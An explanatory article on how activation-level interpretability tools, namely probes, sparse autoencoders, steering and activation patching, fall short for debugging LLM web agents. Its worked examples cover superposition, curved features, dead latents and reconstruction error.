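# The limits of activation-level interpretability for debugging deployed LLM agents

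## What activation-level tools do and what debugging an agent requires

Activation-level interpretability methods study a large language model (LLM) through its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Some methods only read the activations, while others change them and record the effect on the output. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a neural network's computation in terms of its internal parts and how they affect one another. Much of this work has dealt with models that complete a sentence or answer a question, but companies now also run LLMs as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on websites, in code and in other software. When an agent fails, its developers would like to debug it roughly as programmers debug a program.

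### An agent that clicks a missing button

An LLM on its own turns text into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers make it an agent by wrapping it in a harness, ordinary code that builds the prompt, parses the answer, calls outside tools and records what has happened so far. The harness runs a loop of observation, reasoning, action and result until the task ends.

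*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies web agents that name page elements that do not exist. A simplified version of one of its cases shows how the loop works. The agent's task is to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website. The harness fetches the page and turns it into text, called the observation, with a list of elements the agent can act on, including a link labelled "Shop". The model then writes a line of reasoning saying it should search for the car, followed by an action in a fixed format: click the button "Search". The page has no such button, so the click fails, and the harness adds the failed step to the history in the next prompt.

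At step t, the agent takes the action aₜ = π(hₜ, oₜ), where hₜ is the history, oₜ is the observation, and π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on its old state and on aₜ, and the loop repeats. The full sequence of steps for one task is called a trajectory.

Only the LLM has activations. If the harness had dropped a real search box from its summary of the page, the fault would be in the harness, and inspecting the model would not reveal it.

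### Inside the model

The model receives its prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it produces its answer one token at a time. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If x₀ is the starting vector and uₗ is what layer l adds, the total after L layers is

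x_L = x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L

Leaving aside a normalisation step, the model multiplies this total by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. When the agent is about to name its button, "Search" might have a probability of 0.7 and "Shop" 0.1.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer or component produces at one token, such as the residual stream after layer 12 at the last token of the prompt. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward block, and its activation is a single number. For example, a residual stream might have only three numbers, (1, 1, 1), and a neuron might have input weights (1, 0, 1) and output weights (0, 0.5, 0). The neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights and sums the results, which gives 2. A simple activation function that replaces negative values with zero leaves the 2 unchanged,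 so the neuron's activation is 2. The neuron then adds 2 × (0, 0.5, 0) to the stream, which becomes (1, 2, 1).

Real models do this with far more numbers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token. For a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the residual stream alone comes to about 300 million numbers, counted once per layer. Whatever made "Search" more probable than "Shop" is somewhere in a set of numbers like this.

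The layers' contributions add up exactly, but each layer computes its contribution uₗ from what the earlier layers have put into the stream, so changing one contribution also changes later ones.

### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a labelled property. For the missing button, the researcher would collect a few thousand agent steps, label each by whether the named element was on the page, and save the activation at the last prompt token, before the model starts its answer. The probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, and predicts an invalid click when the weighted sum is above some threshold. Training the probe does not change the LLM. The probe measures whether the property can be decoded, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that high accuracy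 does not show that the model uses the property. High accuracy can also come from a different property that correlates with the label. If most of the invalid clicks in the sample happened on car dealers' sites, a probe that detected only those sites would score well without detecting whether the button was on the page.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, needs no labels. It is a small network that rebuilds activations out of a stock of learned directions, using only a few of them at a time. Researchers turned to such dictionaries because single neurons are often polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and a common explanation for this is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions as overlapping directions. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionary approximates an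 activation x by

x ≈ x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a direction and each zⱼ says how strongly latent j, the j-th learned unit, is active. (Most versions also add a constant vector.) An encoder computes the zⱼ from x, and most of them come out as zero. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead cap the number of active latents.

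A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Let x = (3, 1) and λ = 0.1, and let all directions have length 1. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild x exactly with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, at a penalty of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A dictionary with a direction along x can rebuild it exactly with one latent at √10 ≈ 3.16, at a penalty of about 0.32. Training favours the single direction if x, or a vector parallel to it, occurs often enough to justify using a latent for it.

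To label an SAE latent, a researcher looks at the passages on which it is most active and chooses a description such as "search box" or "online shopping". Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Researchers hope that the dⱼ will line up with features, the properties that the model itself represents. But the two terms of the loss reward only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so the premise that the dⱼ match the model's own features needs separate evidence.

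Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. It replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. One common method computes v as the mean activation over examples of the wanted behaviour minus the mean over examples of the unwanted behaviour. For the web agent, v would be the mean over steps with valid clicks minus the mean over steps with invalid ones. This v also includes any other average difference between the two sets, so if the valid clicks came mostly from short pages, v will partly represent short pages. A researcher can also build v from the decoder directions of chosen SAE latents. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an engineer can switch it off at any time.

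Activation patching asks whether a given component matters to an outcome, by replacing its activation with the value from another run. Suppose that two prompts differ in one word. With "Browse for a 2022 Tesla Model 3" the model gives "Shop" a probability of 0.80; with "Search for a 2022 Tesla Model 3" that falls to 0.10, and the missing "Search" button takes its place. Call these the clean run and the corrupted run. The researcher repeats the corrupted run but pastes in, at one layer and one token, the activation saved from the clean run. Say that "Shop" rises to 0.45. The effect, in the form that van Duijn and colleagues give, is the share of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

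(0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5

A value near 1 would mean that restoring this one activation is enough to restore the correct click, and a value near 0 would mean that restoring it alone has little or no effect. (All the numbers are invented.) In a related test, ablation, the researcher sets the component to zero or to its average and observes how the model's behavior changes. Patching gives causal evidence, which a probe does not, but the result could change with a different pair of prompts or a different measure of the outcome.

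All four tools need access to the model's internals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) points out that this restricts most of the methods to models with public weights, while the powerful models behind many safety concerns are often proprietary. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's closed model usually cannot use these tools.

### What a debugger must deliver

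An ordinary script doing the agent's job on the dealer's website might crash because line 41 clicks "Search" regardless of what the page contains. Its programmer would want to find the cause, fix it, leave correct behaviour unchanged, and predict what the script will do on new inputs.

The cause of the script's crash is easy to find. The error message gives the line number, 41, and the programmer can pause the script there, look at the variables, change the label by hand and check that the crash goes away. For the agent, a cause would be a set of activations that, when changed, removes the bad click, together with whatever in the prompt produced those activations. Orgad and colleagues call an explanation faithful if intervening on the components it identifies has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. They also want explanations in terms that a developer can use, and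 give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an unhelpful example.

To repair the script, the programmer replaces the fixed label with a lookup in the page's own list of elements. An agent's developer has more options but less certainty, and can try steering the model or changing its weights. The harness can also refuse any click on an element that is not in the list, which requires no interpretability. That stops the bad click, but the agent still has to do something next, and whatever led it towards "Search" is still there. Repairs based on interpretability should improve on simple fixes like this one. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and not only with each other.

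Programmers use regression tests to check that a repair leaves correct behaviour unchanged, rerunning the script on every site where it used to work. The structure of the code also helps, since a change to one function cannot affect another that shares no data with it. The layers of an LLM all add to the same residual stream, so a developer does not get this separation automatically and has to count both the steps a repair fixes and the steps it breaks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 50 are invalid clicks. A steering vector that corrects 80 per cent of the invalid clicks fixes 40 steps. If it also spoils 6 per cent of the 950 valid steps, it breaks 57, and the agent makes more errors than before. Because correct steps usually far outnumber faulty ones, a repair must introduce new errors at a very low rate to improve the agent overall.

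Reading code is most useful for prediction. After the repair, the script clicks an element only if the element is in the list, and the programmer can see that this holds for every page, including those not yet built. Ordinary debugging does not always get this far. Tests cover a finite number of cases, and faults that depend on the timing of several processes can escape them for years. Still, the conditions are written in the code, and a person can reason from them. An agent's developer would want the same sort of assurance about a new website, a longer trajectory or a reworded prompt. Orgad and colleagues ask that an interpretability finding generalise across random seeds, changed inputs, architectures and model sizes. Most of that list is unnecessary for debugging a single model, but the finding must still hold for changed inputs, because almost all the inputs a deployed agent receives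 differ from those already examined.

A tool can meet one of these requirements and miss the others. A probe might predict invalid clicks on new websites without showing what causes them, and a researcher might locate a cause precisely but find no way to change it without breaking something else. A claim that a method works is therefore hard to assess unless the reader knows which of the four requirements it refers to.

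### Three kinds of limit

A tool may fall short of a requirement because a theorem rules it out, because of the method's current limits, or for reasons that researchers still dispute.

Some limits can be proved under stated assumptions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, each as its own direction, some of the directions must overlap, and a better training method can't prevent the overlap. This limit applies only if the model does represent features as directions, which someone can doubt without disputing the proof.

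Other limits are shortfalls of present methods. Exact activation patching takes a separate run of the model for every component, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of components, as Zhang and colleagues note, and becomes very large for a full search of a large model. Faster hardware or a good approximation would ease this. Experiments alone usually reveal limits of this kind, even when the results are bad. If ten dictionaries fail at a task, we have reason to expect that an eleventh will do badly, but not proof that it must fail.

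Researchers disagree about how far models encode concepts as directions, an assumption on which steering depends. They also disagree about the field's aims. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, but they grant that exploratory work has value without an immediate use. They also discuss David Bau's case for research driven by curiosity, which he makes because nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. On Bau's view, a method that cannot repair a single agent may still be good science. The four requirements describe the narrower interest of a developer whose agent keeps clicking on missing buttons.

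## Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A developer looking for the source of an agent's error might start with single neurons, since each has a fixed place in the model, but neurons that respond to only one property seem to be rare in language models. If one were active exactly when the agent was about to click a missing button, it would be an ideal alarm for that error.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) documents a polysemantic neuron in Pythia, a family of open language models. The neuron activates on many different tokens when particular words come before them, so it responds to a collection of unrelated phrases. An engineer who set an alert on this neuron would be notified about all of those phrases and would have to read the text to find out which one had triggered it.

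### Polysemantic, distributed or in superposition

Anyone can observe polysemanticity by running a lot of text through the model and looking at where a neuron is active. The superposition hypothesis attributes this behavior to the model storing more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. A concept can also be distributed across many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the phrase "social security", which several polysemantic neurons represent together. The combination can be specific to that phrase even though each neuron also responds to others.

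A layer can be polysemantic and distributed without any superposition. Suppose two neurons represent French text along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and car prices along (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, so the layer is polysemantic and distributed. But the directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read either feature without interference from the other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about codes in which every neuron helps represent every input. A concept can also be distributed without polysemanticity, for example if five neurons all respond to French and nothing else.

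Superposition among neurons makes some of them polysemantic. If five neurons represent six features, and every feature affects at least one neuron, then at least two features must share a neuron. In the residual stream, no activation function acts on the numbers one at a time, so Elhage and colleagues don't call them neurons. Superposition can therefore occur there without any polysemantic neurons.

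A polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), an overview of the field, reports an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that regularisation and noise during training can produce such neurons incidentally. Some of the apparent mixing may also come from how researchers count meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that are active for both senses of "bank" and finds that most of them respond to the word itself. Standard measures count these neurons as superposition and so overstate it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader objection from Cammarata, who argues that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern and look mixed only because people have no word for it.

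### Five features in a plane

Take five features and only two dimensions. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours, like the corners of a regular pentagon. To read a feature, multiply the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and add up the results. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings are:

- feature 1: 1
- features 2 and 5, its neighbours: cos 72° = 0.31
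- features 3 and 4: cos 144° = −0.81

The 0.31 is a false signal, a kind of error researchers call interference. The negative readings do no harm if an activation function replaces them with zero. A threshold of 0.5 also removes the 0.31, leaving only feature 1.

This can fail when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, while features 1 and 3 each read only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With the threshold at 0.5, the alarm goes off for feature 2, which is absent, but not for features 1 and 3, which are present. No other way of reading this activation can fix the problem, because feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same activation.

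How much this matters depends on how often the features are active together. If each of the five features is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.1 per cent of tokens. If each is active on 30 per cent of tokens, that rises to 47 per cent. Superposition is therefore a reasonable way to store rarely active features, but a bad way to store common ones.

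Even with one feature active at a time, the threshold has a cost, because features vary in strength. Suppose that strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that all five features are equally common. An alarm for feature 2 then gives these results:

| Threshold | Occurrences of feature 2 missed | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 47% |
| 0.31 | 31% | 0% |

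Somebody who knew all five directions could do better by comparing the readings and keeping only the largest, but an alarm built on one direction can't do this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows that when two features share a single dimension, a reading with a ReLU (the function that replaces negative values with zero) recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. Any purely linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

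Directions overlap less in a high-dimensional space than in the plane. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in magnitude. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so the residual stream has room for far more than 2,304 features. But the errors from these small overlaps add up when many features are active. With 100 other features active at strength 1, and overlaps as likely to be positive as negative, the typical total error is about √100 × 0.02, or 0.2.

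### The toy-model experiments

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks. They trained the networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then restore it:

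h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b contains a constant for each feature. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it stores depends on their sparsity. When all the features are usually active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

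The loss shows why the ReLU makes this difference. When feature i alone is active at strength 1, its false signal on feature j costs

Iⱼ · ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If the two directions have a negative dot product, the loss from interference is zero. If the dot product is positive but small, a slightly negative bⱼ also brings the loss to zero, so training in effect finds the threshold from the pentagon example. Without the ReLU, any overlap adds to the loss, whether it is positive or negative. As the data get sparser, inputs with exactly one active feature make up a growing share of the inputs with any active features, and the benefit of storing an extra feature eventually outweighs the interference.

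These networks have no neurons in the strict sense, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active less than about 8 per cent of the time, every neuron was polysemantic. Between those levels, the networks had both kinds of neuron. In another experiment, networks learned to compute the approximate absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, although the obvious method needs two neurons per feature. This shows that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

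Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt about the toy networks. In those networks, the experimenters chose how many features there were and how rare each one was, but nobody knows either for a large language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition itself to carry over but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

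Gurnee and colleagues found some indirect evidence of superposition in Pythia. In the toy models, superposition occurs alongside large weights and negative biases, and Pythia's weight statistics suggest much more superposition in the first quarter of its feed-forward layers than in the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that seem to respond to a single property, such as whether the text is Python code, but they did not think current methods could establish that such a neuron responds to nothing else.

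### Alarms and ablations that affect the wrong behaviour

The pentagon shows how sharing neurons between features affects a repair if we treat its two coordinates as two neurons and ignore the fact that real activation functions suppress negative values. Suppose feature 1 lies along the first neuron and leads the agent to click a missing button. An alarm on the first neuron with a threshold of 0.25 goes off for feature 1, but also for features 2 and 5, which have nothing to do with buttons.

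The developer ablates the neuron by setting it to zero. Feature 1 disappears, as intended. Features 2 and 5 lose 10 per cent of their strength, and features 3 and 4 lose 65 per cent. If the agent used feature 3 to recognise prices, it may now misread them, and tests that only look for missing buttons won't catch the error.

In this example, the ablated neuron lies exactly along feature 1's direction, so removing that direction would have done the same damage however the developer had found it. Removing a feature's direction would do much less damage in a large model. If two directions have a cosine of 0.02, removing one reduces the other's strength by about 0.04 per cent. But a single neuron in a large model can still carry a large share of several features, so ablating it can do far more damage than removing one feature's direction.

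Labels are also less reliable than they look. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models seem to have a clear meaning at their strongest activations but respond to other things at lower strengths. They saw a similar pattern in the toy networks, where a neuron often had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. If a developer labeled a neuron "search box" from its top passages and then lowered the alarm threshold to catch weaker cases, the neuron's other meanings would also trigger the alarm.

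### Features that are circles or curves

Unlike the features discussed so far, some features can't be described as a direction with a strength. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the activations for the days of the week form a ring in Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and so do those for the months. Moving an activation around its ring changed the model's probabilities for the names of days or months.

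In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar shapes in Llama 3.1-8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours. They call these shapes manifolds, meaning smooth curves or surfaces with few dimensions. Moving an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape. Both teams picked concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle and put them into template sentences, so their results show that such features exist but not how common they are.

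Steering is harder when activations lie on a ring. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Thursday is at about 154. Adding Thursday's direction to a Monday activation gives a point at 77 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and only 0.45 from the centre, where the model may never have produced an activation. No fixed vector can move every day forward by one either, because adding the same vector to all seven points shifts the whole circle rather than rotating it. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains why steering with single dictionary latents is often ineffective or brittle.

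The same geometry determines what a latent can detect. In a dictionary that uses ReLUs, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that one latent can separate a concept from everything else only if such a boundary exists. If cold, mild and hot lie in that order on a straight line, no single latent can pick out "mild", though two latents together can, one active above cold and the other below hot. No set of latents that must all be active can pick out "cold or hot", because any region of this kind that contains both ends also contains the middle. (These results concern what latents could represent, and training may not find the right ones.)

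When the days of the week lie on a circle, a flat boundary can separate any one day from the other six. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of dictionary on Llama and found latents that were selective for particular days. For calendar years, some latents tracked the last digit and others tracked the decade. Together, the latents preserve the feature's shape, but a developer looking at one latent sees only a small piece of it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a dictionary allowed too few active latents must split such a feature to reconstruct it accurately.

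Curved features are compatible with superposition. Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds. The usual picture is the special case in which each manifold is a straight ray. Superposition occurs when the manifolds together need more dimensions than the layer has. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks fit this description exactly, and they say their use of the word "manifold" is partly a hope.

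A model could also store information nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues give an example of packing two numbers into one by rounding the first down to one decimal place and putting the second in the later places, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352. They doubt that models do this much, since most of a network's computation is linear and the model would have to unpack the numbers before using them. They offer this view as an intuition and call for experiments to test it.

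## Dead latents and what a dictionary leaves out

Even if a model stores its features as plain directions, a sparse autoencoder may not find them all. Some of its latents also stop activating. Researchers can count these dead latents, and in language models they now have remedies that work well. The features that have no latent are a bigger problem for a developer, and nobody can count how many there are.

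### How a latent dies

A dead latent never, or almost never, activates over a large sample of text, often 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of the basic kind, the encoder gives latent j a score,

sⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ

where wⱼ is a list of weights and bⱼ is a constant. The latent's activation zⱼ equals the score if the score is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the weights are (1, −1) and the constant is −0.5. On the activation (1, 3) the score is −2.5, so the latent is silent.

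Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. Raising the first weight from 1 to 1.01 moves the score to −2.49. The latent still outputs zero and the loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero. The gradient for the latent's direction dⱼ is also zero, because the dictionary multiplies dⱼ by that output. If the score is negative on every input, training never changes the latent's own weights.

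TopK dictionaries cap the number of active latents by keeping only the k highest scores. A latent can therefore also die with a positive score, if at least k other latents score higher on every input.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many deaths to a constant offset in the activations. In their example, one number in the activation is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large number starts with −10 in its score and never activates. A latent with a weight of +0.01 starts with +10 and activates on everything. For randomly initialised latents, they derive the share that starts with a negative score on every input:

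share dead = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the size of the average activation divided by the typical size of the variation around it, and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. When γ is 1, the formula gives one latent in 100,000. When γ is 15, roughly the value for the biology model AlphaFold3, it gives 39 per cent of latents.

Latents can also die during training. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) found that when the offset was large, most dead units in its sparse autoencoders had worked at first.

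### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Resampling restarts dead latents, which have been silent over a long stretch of text. At intervals during training, the researcher gives them new weights that point towards directions the dictionary reconstructs poorly. If the activation (3, 1) comes back as (3, 0), the error is (0, 1), and a restarted latent might get that direction. Its score on this activation would then be positive, and it could learn again. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, resampled their baseline dictionaries four times during training.

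For their own TopK dictionaries, the same team at OpenAI used an auxiliary loss, which works continuously:

1. Flag every latent that has not activated for 10 million tokens.
2. Run the dictionary as usual and compute the error, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the flagged latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use them alone to build an estimate ê of the error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the training loss, multiplied by a small number, typically 1/32.

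Suppose the error is again (0, 1), and a dead latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a score of 0.5, too low to rank among the top k. Its estimate of the error is 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), so the auxiliary loss is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. Training can lower this loss by raising the latent's score and turning its direction towards (0, 1). The auxiliary loss therefore gives the dead latent a gradient, which moves it towards a direction the live latents don't cover.

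Gao and colleagues also started each latent with its encoder weights parallel to its direction. With neither this step nor the auxiliary loss, up to 90 per cent of latents died in their tests. The auxiliary loss added only about 10 per cent to the computation. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used the same loss on a text-embedding model and cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38, out of 9,216.

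Simon and colleagues found that the loss speeds the recovery of latents outranked by others, but not of latents whose scores are always negative. The version in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses only the positive part of each score, which may explain the difference. A latent with a negative score adds nothing to ê, so it again gets no gradient. For these latents, Simon and colleagues recommend subtracting the average activation before training. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent.

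### Dead shares in 2024 and 2026

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues published theirs for GPT-4. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it did not activate across 10 million tokens.

| Model | Latents | Dead | Live latents (approx.) |
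|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary had half as many latents as Anthropic's largest, but more of them worked.

Dead latents have since become rare in dictionaries for language models. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports almost none in its main dictionaries of 65,536 latents, trained with the auxiliary loss. Without that loss, between 54 and 69 per cent of the latents in the standard design died in short training runs on Gemma-2-2B. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* trained eight dictionaries per layer, each with 16,384 latents, and recorded at most three dead latents in any dictionary. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents for every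 language model they tried, but the same settings left 72 per cent of latents dead on AlphaFold3.

A dictionary with few dead latents can still leave a lot out. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on all 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. At most 70 of the 4,608 latents in any layer were dead, yet the dictionaries did not reconstruct 15 to 23 per cent of the variance in the activations.

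### Rare latents, constant latents and missing features

A rare latent can look dead if the sample is too small, even though it might be the one that would alert a developer to a problem. If a latent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of activating on each token, a sample of 100,000 tokens will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, while a sample of 10 million will almost certainly catch it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that counts over a single training batch often mark rare, meaningful latents as dead, and uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens instead. Even a long window can miss some latents. In tests on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that many supposedly dead latents still activated, but much too rarely for its window to detect.

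A latent that is active on almost every token has the opposite problem, because knowing that it was active doesn't help identify what went wrong at a particular step. How strongly it activates may still be informative. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent that was active on about 40 per cent of tokens and activated more strongly later in the text, so it tracked position.

A developer can list the dead, rare and constant latents in a dictionary, but not the features for which training never learned a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They could see this gap because they had a complete list of boroughs to check against. A developer has no such list of the features that might make an agent try to click a button that isn't there.

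Suppose the agent clicks "Search" because of a feature that has no latent in the dictionary. The developer opens the dictionary at that step and finds latents for cars, shopping and web forms. The labels may all be accurate, and the list may look like an explanation, but switching these latents off one by one won't isolate the cause. The missing feature can therefore lead the developer to investigate the wrong cause. Dead latents waste some of the dictionary's capacity, and reviving them frees it, but the freed capacity may not go to the feature that caused the click.

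A feature missing from the dictionary may still be represented by a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A developer could in principle find such a combination, but would have to know which latents to combine.

### The part that the dictionary does not rebuild

Whatever the latents fail to capture, alone or together, is in the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. The usual measure of its size is explained variance, which Korznikov and colleagues define as

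1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E is the average over many tokens. If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 100 and the average squared reconstruction error is 20, the dictionary explains 80 per cent of the variance. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65 per cent for their three dictionaries, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained.

Explained variance counts all errors of the same size equally, whether or not the model uses the lost information. To test whether the loss of information affects the model's output, researchers replace x with the rebuilt activation x̂, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public suite of more than 400 dictionaries, uses this rise in the model's loss as its main measure of accuracy.

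The score depends heavily on the baseline, which is the model's loss with the activation set to zero. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the rebuilt activation and 12.0 with the activation set to zero, the dictionary recovers 98 per cent of the loss. That figure is high only because setting the activation to zero does so much damage. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent on this scale, yet with the rebuilt activation in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

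Researchers know much less about what the error contains. Gao and colleagues found that activations later in a text are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because they hold more features. They also found that relatively small errors at the first token of a text did unusually large harm to the model's predictions, so the size of an error is a poor guide to its importance.

Gao and colleagues also found that the error seemed to approach a floor as dictionaries grew, which surprised them because an arbitrarily large dictionary can rebuild any activation perfectly. They suspect that activations mix components with more and less structure, down to pure noise. When they trained dictionaries on random noise, the error fell roughly as n^−0.04, where n is the number of latents, compared with n^−0.26 on GPT-2. Doubling the dictionary removes about 3 per cent of the error on noise and 16 per cent on GPT-2.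 Much of GPT-2's error is therefore structure that a larger dictionary can capture. Gao and colleagues say they don't fully understand the rest, and it may include features as well as noise.

A developer can test whether the error matters to a particular failure by replacing x with x̂ at the step where the agent clicks "Search". If the agent still makes the bad click, the rebuilt part is enough to produce it. If the agent no longer makes it, something in the error may have been necessary, though the replacement may also have damaged the model in an unrelated way.

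### A failure that occurs once in a million tokens

Suppose the agent's failure has its own feature, active on one token in a million. Korznikov and colleagues trained their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens, which would include about 500 examples. At roughly 4,100 tokens per training batch, one batch in 244 would contain an example.

Five hundred examples might be enough to learn a direction, but the training loss gives them very little weight. Gao and colleagues measure a latent's importance by its average squared activation over all tokens, which approximates how much it reduces the squared error. If the failure's feature has strength 5 when active, leaving it out adds about 25 to the squared error on those tokens. Averaged over all tokens, this adds 25 / 1,000,000 = 0.000025, compared with a total error of 20 in the earlier example. Leaving out a feature of the same strength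 that is active on 1 per cent of tokens would add 0.25, which is 10,000 times as much. Rebuilding that common feature 0.01 per cent better therefore reduces the loss as much as capturing the failure completely.

Training could assign a latent to the failure if the number of latents were unlimited, but there are only 73,728, and using one for something more common will usually reduce the loss more. Korznikov and colleagues also saw this bias toward frequent features in artificial data.

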